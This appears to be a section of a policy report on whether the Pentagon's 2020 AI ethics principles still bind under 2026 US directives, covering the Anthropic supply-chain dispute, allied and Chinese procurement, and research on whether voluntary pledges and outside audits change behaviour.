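| Put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services | 8 July 2026 | Responsible | Suppliers can't set limits stricter than the law |
| Make it possible to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release | None | Reliable | Testers have less time with each model |
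| Set benchmarks for "model objectivity" | 9 April 2026 | Equitable | Work on bias may shift towards political slant |
| Let a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" waive requirements that no statute imposes | None | All five | The board could waive rules based on the principles |
| Bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy | None | All five | Officials could rewrite the toolkit and other guidance |

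The board may matter most. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where the Pentagon must eliminate "blockers". The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who sets up the board, also oversees the AI office and helps review autonomous weapons before development, so one official has a part in both applying and removing the checks. The board can't override a statute, but the ethical principles and much of the Pentagon's testing policy are internal rules. Hegseth did not tell the board to publish its waivers.

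Hegseth didn't mention the principles, so he neither withdrew nor reaffirmed them. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) correctly reports the omission, but its headline overstates what the strategy did. The article also describes a long-standing Pentagon preference for "meaningful human control", whereas the wording in Directive 3000.09, which Hegseth didn't withdraw either, is "appropriate levels of human judgment".

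The principles appear to have remained in force. The directive that quotes them still applied after January, and GAO later published an audit based on them. Congress had already told the Pentagon to assess its models' compliance with ethical principles by 2028. Hegseth told the AI office to align guidance with his strategy, which would allow it to rewrite the voluntary toolkit but probably not to cancel an earlier Secretary's memorandum.

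A principle can stay in force and still lose influence. Suppose the manager of the radar-hunting drone adds a stop command, finds that it fails when an enemy jams the radio link, and needs two months to fix it. The 2020 principles give the manager a reason to wait for the fix. But under the January strategy, the AI office ranks many AI projects "by speed and impact", and future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions. Hegseth set no measure for safety. A manager who waits might therefore fall in the rankings and get no credit for the repair.

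### The June 2026 order

President Trump's order of 5 June 2026 went further by repealing existing safeguards. It rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had signed in October 2024, "and associated guidance". The framework issued with the memorandum had prohibited some uses of AI, such as removing people from critical steps in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It had also required agencies to assess and test uses with a high impact on people's rights or safety.

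The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says the old memorandum was repealed because it had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". The privacy group EPIC objects that the new order gives agencies little information on how to protect rights, and its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* calls the order's references to civil liberties "lip service".

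The White House did plan a replacement, and officials had 90 days, until 3 September, to write a new policy on AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements. The policy was to follow the rules for civilian agencies as far as "appropriate". A classified annex was due by the same date, so outsiders will not be able to compare the whole new framework with the old one.

The repeal doesn't appear to cover the Pentagon's five principles, which are four years older than the Biden memorandum and so can hardly count as guidance associated with it. However, the order also requires the Pentagon to bring all relevant policies into line with the order's goals and to review them every year.

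Some of those goals, such as reliable and controllable AI, resemble the principles. Equity has only a partial counterpart, a ban on using AI to "embed ideological bias". Traceability has no clear counterpart, although the Pentagon needs good records to show that it follows any of the other principles.

The order also bars any company from having the power to block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that troops depend on. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the order's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. By June, the Pentagon had been arguing with one supplier about such questions for more than six months.

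### The dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, which is also responsible for the principles, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic allowed the Pentagon some uses it denied to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations. But its terms always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

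In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible, so obeying it would not protect Americans well enough. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

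The Pentagon answered that a company should have no veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, said that in a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. Needing a company's permission during an operation would be a real problem for a commander. Thayer (2026) makes the same case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful uses. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond these usage limits.

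Each side could have quoted the Pentagon's own principles, Anthropic on the reliability of autonomous warfare and the Pentagon on its own people remaining responsible for decisions. None of the five principles bans autonomous weapons. Gregory Allen, who helped write the Pentagon's AI policy, explained in Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026) that the policy requires extra scrutiny of new offensive autonomous weapons but doesn't forbid them. The Pentagon therefore didn't breach its principles merely by refusing Anthropic's limits.

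The Pentagon went beyond refusing and threatened Anthropic. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and called the company's concerns "understandable", but then gave it three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

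Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal supply chain risk designation followed in early March. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), no American company had received one before.

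### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation under one of them on 26 March and ruled mostly for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The Pentagon justified the designation solely with a four-page memorandum, in which it argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. The government backed away from that argument after the evidence showed that the company cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had written "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a possible contract.

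The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other statute. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the Pentagon's decision 2–1. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

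On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request still seemed to be pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the statute that the Washington court considered. Lin's ruling rejected the wider ban, but Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

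The lawsuits were about free speech, due process and the Secretary's power over suppliers. Neither court had to decide whether the Pentagon was following its AI principles, which give companies no enforceable rights. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not have put the company's two limits back into a contract.

### Other suppliers

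Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that they had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater". He was describing a competitor on the day his own company lost its government business, so the memo is weak evidence about OpenAI's safeguards.

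On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Under Hegseth's January instruction, their contracts should contain the "any lawful use" language by now. A contract with that language could still include safeguards, such as required tests, records or technical support. The public can't judge how strong any such safeguards are without seeing the full contracts.

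The phrase "any lawful use" also sets a lower standard than the Pentagon's own policy. If the Deputy Secretary waived an autonomous weapon's senior review, using the weapon could still be lawful, and the supplier of its software would have no contractual grounds to object. In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed a firmer solution, a bill that would require a person to decide when and how to launch autonomous weapons and bar the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance. If Congress passed it, two limits much like Anthropic's would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose.

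### What a supplier's contract can verify

Anthropic's two limits were more specific than most of the published principles, and they bound the Pentagon by contract. But they gave Anthropic almost no way to verify the Pentagon's conduct. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use. The version of Claude made for national security gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

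A company in this position might still learn of a breach from a leak or from another contractor. In one example of the second route, an Anthropic executive commented to another software supplier about the use of Claude in a military operation. Michael later cited the comment as a sign of Anthropic's hostility. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about legality, ethics or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use. If asking about an operation can count against a supplier, other suppliers will probably ask less often.

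This outcome is especially bad for the principle of reliability. The Defense Innovation Unit had wanted suppliers to report faults without fear of penalties. Anthropic told the Pentagon that its product was unsuitable for a dangerous use and then lost far more than that one use. Lin found that Anthropic was punished mainly for its public criticism, not for its warnings about Claude's limits, but other suppliers may still fear being penalized for reporting faults.

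The Pentagon fought hard against limits that nobody outside could check, possibly because contracts still influence an organisation from within. Military lawyers read them, and might have said no to an officer who wanted to use Claude in a prohibited way. The Pentagon may also have been defending its authority, and may not have wanted other suppliers to ask for similar terms. It gave up a model with what Hegseth called "exquisite capabilities", so it evidently placed a high value on avoiding such limits.

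This doesn't show that the Pentagon planned to use Claude in either prohibited way. Trump told *Time* in April that he would not let AI make lethal decisions. But at a Senate hearing later that month, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand complained that she had not heard Hegseth make the same promise about final targeting decisions.

A better contract could let outsiders check how a system is used without letting them stop it. For example, a cleared inspector could examine a random sample of the risk scores each month, along with the requests behind them, and report prohibited uses to the Pentagon and Congress. Commanders would not need to call anyone during an operation. This would also fit the June order, which forbids companies to disable or secretly change a system but doesn't forbid outsiders to look at its records.

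### NATO's purchases and China's tenders

In April 2025 NATO's military headquarters announced the alliance's best-known AI purchase, a version of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir, for work that includes intelligence, targeting and planning. NATO bought the system only six months after stating its requirements and planned to start using it within about 30 days. In November 2025 NATO's communications agency also bought an isolated cloud system from Google for a training and analysis centre in Poland.

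The Maven purchase tests NATO's most precise promise, which is to assess risks before it deploys AI. An inspector would only need to find the assessment and compare its date with the date staff began using the software. NATO does not appear to have published an assessment, though it may well have one and keep it secret because it could reveal weaknesses in a targeting system. NATO could settle the question of timing by publishing the assessment's date and the name of the office that approved it.

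Chinese procurement records reveal more than one might expect, because parts of the PLA advertise contracts openly. CSET has studied them several times:

- *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts that PLA units and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. Its aim was to find out what the PLA was buying and from whom.
- *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) used 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024 to identify suppliers, including many firms outside the traditional defence industry.
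- *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) drew on thousands of requests for proposals from the same two years to work out which capabilities the PLA wanted.

None of these studies was designed to count how many tenders require tests, human control or records, and nobody else appears to have published such a count. Award notices are a poor source for this count because they often list little more than the product, the buyer and the winner. Requests for proposals are a better source because they specify what a system must do.

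A researcher could draw 200 of these Chinese tenders at random and record whether each one requires acceptance tests, a way for an operator to suspend the system, and a log of its decisions. If none mentioned suspension, probably fewer than about 1.5% of all such tenders do. The researcher would also need to check American tenders, because buyers everywhere leave some requirements to general regulations or classified annexes. A low count in China would mean little if the American count were just as low. Public tenders also leave out secret programmes, which probably include many of the weapons that matter most.

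So far, the procurement studies show that China is buying a great deal of military AI from many suppliers. They neither support nor undermine its diplomats' demand that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time.

### Abandonment, change of policy or survival

The American record supports at least three interpretations. One is that the Pentagon has abandoned its principles in practice. Hegseth redefined responsible AI without mentioning the principles, ranked projects by speed, and punished a supplier that wanted stricter limits. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a similar shift in the June order, from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". But the administration could have withdrawn the principles with a one-page memorandum, and it hasn't.

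Another interpretation is that this was an ordinary change of policy. Voters elected a new president, whose Defense Secretary judged, within his authority, that falling behind China was more dangerous than making some mistakes with AI. This explains the events well, but it also confirms that the principles can't bind a later Secretary. A Secretary who openly changes policy would normally amend the old text too. Leaving it in place lets the Pentagon keep some credit for principles that its newer orders give managers less reason to follow.

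The principles may also survive in directives and habits. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model, without Anthropic's supervision, before anyone in the Pentagon can use it in operations. Lin's order describes this as the normal procedure. Allen believes the existing system protects effectively against misuse, but he helped design it. These checks might exist even without the principles.

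Evidence that outsiders don't yet have could separate these interpretations.

| What to look for | If the Pentagon abandoned the principles | If it changed policy | If the principles survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next version of Directive 3000.09 | It drops the principles and puts nothing in their place | It sets out different standards and explains why | It still requires AI to be consistent with them |
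| Waivers from the Barrier Removal Board | Many waivers of safety tests, with few records | Waivers with written reasons and time limits | Few waivers of safety tests |
| Tests of models deployed within 30 days | Teams skip tests to meet the target | Teams use a new and shorter standard test | Teams run the old tests faster, or miss the target |
| A weapon whose stop command fails | The Pentagon fields it without comment | A senior official accepts the risk in writing | The Pentagon delays it until engineers fix the fault |

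The last row would be the most informative, because it concerns a decision about a real weapon. There should be plenty of cases to examine, since American officials told ABC News that the Army had sent nearly 10,000 AI-powered drones to the Middle East after the war with Iran began. An auditor could ask how many drones failed a test before they were sent and what happened to the ones that failed.

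The evidence so far best fits a change of policy, with some older checks still working. The case that the principles were abandoned would be much stronger if the board's records showed that it had waived safety tests without giving reasons.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command will soon provide another test. Hegseth announced the plan on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together, and a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's first operations. Its planners want authority to buy equipment. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo, quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A command that both buys drones and fights with them would have strong reasons to field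 them quickly, so it matters whether someone outside it can refuse a drone that fails its tests.

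## How other voluntary pledges and codes have fared

Only a few bodies have published principles for military AI, and most of their records are secret, so no one can tell whether such promises usually change behaviour. There is far more evidence in other fields, where thousands of factories have joined environmental programmes and nearly every state has ratified human rights treaties. Even there, counting kept promises can mislead, because organisations may choose promises they would have kept anyway.

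### Perfect compliance, no effect

Suppose ten militaries consider a pledge to test every targeting system for at least 20 hours. Six already test theirs for 30 hours, and the other four test theirs for 5. The six sign because they already meet the requirement, the four don't sign, and a year later all ten test their systems for as long as they did before.

| | Militaries | Hours of testing before | Hours a year later | Share that meets the 20-hour standard |
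|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 6 | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| Did not sign | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0% |

Every signatory keeps its promise, and signatories test six times as long as non-signatories. The pledge caused none of this extra testing, but a careless analyst might credit it with all 25 extra hours per system.

A pledge can also change behavior without being kept. If one of the four signed and raised its testing from 5 hours to 15, it would be breaking its promise even though the pledge had tripled its testing.

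George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states may mostly sign treaties that ask for little more than they would do anyway. They were responding to scholars who had noticed that states obey most of the treaties they sign, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. They recommended looking at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it moves states from what they would otherwise have done. Deeper treaties create more temptation to cheat, so they probably need more enforcement.

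Beth Simmons found that states that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for ordinary trade were more likely to follow it. Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) allowed for unobserved conditions that lead states to accept such a rule, and found that the commitment itself did little to constrain them. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared similar states using another method and still found that the commitment had an effect. These studies examined the same treaty, so the answer can depend on the method.

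The Pentagon faces the same problem. The Defense Innovation Unit noticed a link between responsible AI and better work, but this may only mean that well-run companies are good at both. Teams that use the Pentagon's voluntary toolkit are probably careful already. To find out whether the toolkit helps, the Pentagon could require a random half of 100 new projects to use it, then compare how many faults testers find in each half.

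### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. It had ten guiding principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices.

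Responsible Care had much in common with the military principles. Its codes listed what firms had to do but didn't specify how much they had to cut pollution, so a firm could arguably meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper. Firms assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. The association could expel members but had never expelled one for falling short, an approach that one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

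The programme's effects are unusually easy to study because federal law made chemical plants report their toxic emissions whether or not they had joined. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used these reports to follow 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size and type.

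Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of emissions cuts rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. Members also improved more slowly in a separate analysis of performance relative to industry, but this difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms. It is therefore safer to conclude that the programme didn't help than that it did harm.

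The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so many members could truthfully have announced large cuts. Only the comparison with non-members shows that the programme didn't cause them. Similarly, if a military reports better tests of its AI since it published principles, the principles may not be the cause, because testing tools have improved for everyone.

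Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with the selection problem more directly. They used the fact that a company usually joins with all its plants. If Dow Chemical joined because of political pressure over a plant in New Jersey, its plant in Louisiana would join too. That pressure gives Dow no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana, so a change there is more likely to come from membership. This assumes that cleaner technology doesn't spread easily between a company's plants.

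The study covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. On average, membership did not reduce a plant's pollution per worker. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7–9%, enough to offset about a year of the average plant's reductions.

In these studies, the firms that joined Responsible Care seem to have been those that found it harder to cut pollution. Weak performers have good reason to join a programme that makes all its members look alike. The militaries with the most to hide could likewise be among the keenest to publish principles, so observers can't assume that signatories are better than average.

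### Outside auditors, and who pays them

Results are better for ISO 14001, an international standard for managing a facility's effects on the environment. Setting up the required system and having an outsider audit it can cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American facilities, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. They estimated that certification reduced the time a facility spent violating clean-air rules by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

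The raw difference was much smaller. Certified facilities were in breach 11.4% of the time and uncertified ones 12.5%, a gap of about four days a year. The rest of the estimated effect comes from statistical adjustments, including one for how facilities decide whether to join. Those with middling records were more likely to join than those that always or never complied. The finding depends heavily on these adjustments, though they may well be right.

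Potoski and Prakash suspected that outside audits made the difference, and managers and regulators told them that audits discouraged shirking, but they had no direct test of this. One became possible when Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare members with other chemical plants before and after the change. It found that the requirement had no discernible effect on emissions.

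An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests why an outside audit can fail. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the plant chose and paid. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, but the engineers found that 59% did. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably skipped some of the tests.

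The researchers and the state regulator then moved a random 233 of 473 plants to a new system. The regulator's side assigned the auditors and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, and engineers rechecked a fifth of their readings. In the second year, auditors also earned bonuses for accuracy. Auditors under the new system became 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants cut the most. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the incentives mattered more than which auditors were chosen.

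Random assignment removes the selection problem, so this is the strongest evidence on audits here. But the plants hadn't volunteered. The law already set numerical limits, and the regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. The experiment therefore shows how much honest auditing adds to a rule that already has a threshold and a penalty, which the military principles mostly lack.

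King and Lenox also point to a more successful voluntary programme, the American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Joseph Rees, who studied it in detail, credited it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave the federal regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Members therefore knew that a bad assessment could lead to a penalty. The institute also had few members, and regulation limited competition between them, so firms had less reason to cheat.

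### Human rights treaties and the people who use them

Human rights treaties are legally binding, but they resemble voluntary pledges in that the UN committees that monitor them can't force a government to comply. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, examined whether governments that ratified these treaties became less likely to murder, torture or imprison people for political reasons. They rated these abuses from 1976 to 1999 on a five-point scale, mainly using the US State Department's annual reports.

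Governments that had ratified more of the six main treaties tended to have slightly worse records, even after allowing for past repression, wealth and democracy. The difference was no longer statistically significant when Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also allowed for conditions in each year, but they still found no sign of improvement. Guatemala had ratified all six treaties by 1992, and its violations reached an extreme level in 1994 and 1995.

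Governments might have looked worse only because ratification brought closer scrutiny. To check, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui drew a random sample of 15 countries. For those that had ratified the torture convention, they compared State Department reports from three years before and three years after ratification. They found no systematic increase in the reports' coverage of torture.

Countries whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations had better records. In the main model, membership in 230 more organisations was associated with about enough improvement to offset the harm associated with one more treaty. The average country had about 495 memberships. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui concluded that governments often ratify treaties as window dressing, but that activists can then use the treaties against them. Selection could affect this result too, because governments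 that let their citizens join hundreds of international groups are probably more tolerant to begin with.

Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, is more optimistic about ratification itself. Using statistics and case studies, Simmons finds that ratification improves human rights practice on average, mainly because people at home use the treaty to make demands, in campaigns and in court. Simmons expects this to work best in countries between stable democracy and stable dictatorship, where people have a reason to make demands and some chance of success.

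Domestic courts may also influence which governments ratify. Powell and Staton, in *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violation*, argue that if governments consider ratification and compliance together, researchers should test the two decisions together. A government that expects its own judges to enforce a ban on torture has to consider before signing whether it can accept the ban's limits, while a government with weak courts can sign without much thought.

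These researchers disagree about whether ratification helps on average. But Simmons, like Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, attributes improvements mainly to people who invoke the promise, not to the UN's monitoring.

### AI companies and the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, including Google, OpenAI and Palantir. Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find weaknesses, protect the models from theft and report publicly on risks. The White House created no way to monitor whether the companies kept these promises.

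Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%) and Apple lowest (13%).

| Commitment or part of one | Result |
|---|---|
| Protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model | 17% on average; 11 companies scored zero |
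| Rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% on average; eight companies scored zero |
| Sharing information with governments | Two of 16 companies |
| Testing for all the listed types of risk | Two of 16 companies |
| Helping citizens understand AI | No company |
| Reporting what models can do | All 16 companies |

Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues give 23% for protecting model weights, but the individual company scores they describe fit the lower figure. They suggest that the companies' perfect record on reporting capabilities reflects market incentives, since a company that wants to sell a model will advertise what the model can do.

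These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that it had met the indicator. A company with excellent but secret protection against theft would score zero. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Scores could also be too generous. Meta got a point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Several companies that don't make models for generating images or sound got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound.

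Vague wording made the scoring harder. Wang and colleagues had to decide for themselves what counts as "empowering" a safety team. Two people scored each company independently and agreed on 76% of their decisions, and the whole team settled the rest.

The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed what the companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better, which would again be a selection effect. To measure whether the commitments constrained the companies, they would have needed scores from before the companies signed, or from similar companies that never did. They recommend that, six months after making a commitment, companies report what they have done and whether they would have done it anyway.

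### Google's pledge on weapons

Google made a more specific pledge in June 2018, soon after its employees protested against Project Maven, not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, or for surveillance that violates international norms. On 4 February 2025 it removed both pledges from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, argued in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

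The pledge may have constrained Google while it lasted. In October 2018 the company withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI principles. But Google also said that parts of the contract went beyond its government certifications. If it was unlikely to win anyway, it gave up little by withdrawing, and citing its principles made it look good.

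Google broke no law and faced no automatic penalty when it removed its pledge. By May 2026 it was one of the companies with a new Pentagon AI agreement. The withdrawal was easy to detect because anyone could compare the old list with the new one. It is much harder to detect when an organisation changes its practice but leaves its published text in place. Google's pledge lasted less than seven years, and military equipment often stays in service for decades, so a buyer or an ally can't rely on such a promise for the lifetime of a weapon.

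### Experiments on developers and voters

A code of ethics could work without penalties if it changed how engineers think. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in the experiment Munn describes, *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 dilemmas each, based on real situations. One resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests so that diesel cars would pass them.

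Reading the code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions. In the Volkswagen case, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code (43%) were willing to write the cheating software, as were 21 of the 56 who hadn't (38%).

The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. For a simple comparison between groups of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the code would have had to change about 27 in every 100 professionals' answers to a dilemma. Participants also reported what they would do, which may differ from what they do at work. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and two that found no significant effect.

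People in the comparison group were told that their imaginary company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured what a detailed code adds to a general appeal to ethics. This comparison is useful for armed forces, which were teaching officers about duty and the law of war long before they published AI principles.

One result suggests that teaching engineers about real failures could influence them more than teaching principles alone. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so knowing the story may not explain the whole difference. A military could test the idea cheaply by teaching a random half of its new AI staff about real failures and the other half about the principles alone.

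Other experiments test whether voters punish leaders who break their word, as audience-cost theory assumes. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz asked Americans about a president responding to an invasion abroad. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher if the president threatened to intervene and then didn't than if the president stayed out from the start. In *Promises or Policies?* (2014), Stephen Chaudoin found that breaking a trade agreement mattered much less to people who already had strong views on trade, who cared more about the policy than the promise.

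None of these experiments concerned AI, and nobody seems to have published one on whether voters would punish a government for breaking its military AI principles. Chaudoin's result gives some reason to doubt that they would. Voters who badly want better drones would probably forgive a skipped test, and those who oppose drones would object even if the military had promised nothing. An experiment could isolate the effect of the broken promise by telling all participants that untested software had caused a strike on the wrong building, and telling only half of them that the military had promised to test it.

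### What carries over to secret programmes

Members of Responsible Care did no better than other firms, even though their emissions were public. This suggests that outsiders should expect little from a pledge that nobody checks or enforces. An observer who knows only that a military has published unenforced principles should start with the same expectation, and change it only on evidence about that military's rules and conduct.

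Outside audits can work for military AI if the people who run a programme don't choose or pay the auditor. A contractor that hires a laboratory to test its own targeting software is choosing and paying its own auditor, as firms did under Gujarat's old system. The Pentagon's test office could instead assign laboratories at random from a list of those with security clearance, pay them from its own budget and repeat a fifth of the tests. This wouldn't require publishing the results, but it would require staff, and the office has lost about half of its people.

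The Gujarat figures are also a reason to be suspicious of self-assessments, including those NATO expects from its project managers. If paid outsiders missed most violations, people assessing their own work may miss them too.

Penalties are harder to transfer to military AI. The regulator in Gujarat could close a factory while others kept producing. A defence ministry with only one system for detecting incoming drones can't easily switch it off as a penalty for incomplete records. Smaller penalties are more believable, such as withholding part of a contractor's payment or delaying a manager's next phase of funding until the records are complete. The nuclear institute is an encouraging precedent because its inspectors could pass a bad assessment to a regulator without publishing it. A military's own testers could do the same if they had the right to report a failed test directly to a legislative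 committee with security clearance.

Help from domestic groups carries over least to military AI. Victims of torture and their families usually know what happened to them, and can tell a lawyer or a journalist. A family whose house was hit by a drone is unlikely to know whether software chose the target, and often lives in a country whose courts have no power over the military responsible. Operators, engineers and testers do know, but most of them face prosecution if they disclose classified information to the public.

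Secret programmes also lack the data that made these studies possible. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. The closest military equivalent to their data would be a compulsory record of AI failures and near misses, like the one in the Senate committee's draft bill. With a few years of such records, a researcher with security clearance could compare projects that followed the principles closely with similar projects that didn't.

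## Whether one state can check another's military AI

The United States and China may share a principle on military AI. On 20 November 2026, the day after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. Neither government can audit the other's weapons programmes, so each would need another way to check whether the other keeps such a promise.

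### What Bessent announced

Bessent described the agreement in three ways, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence". This is the broadest version, and it would cover a drone's choice of a single truck as a target. He then said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", which might exempt that choice. Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general could satisfy this last version by approving a campaign, even if software chose every target afterwards.

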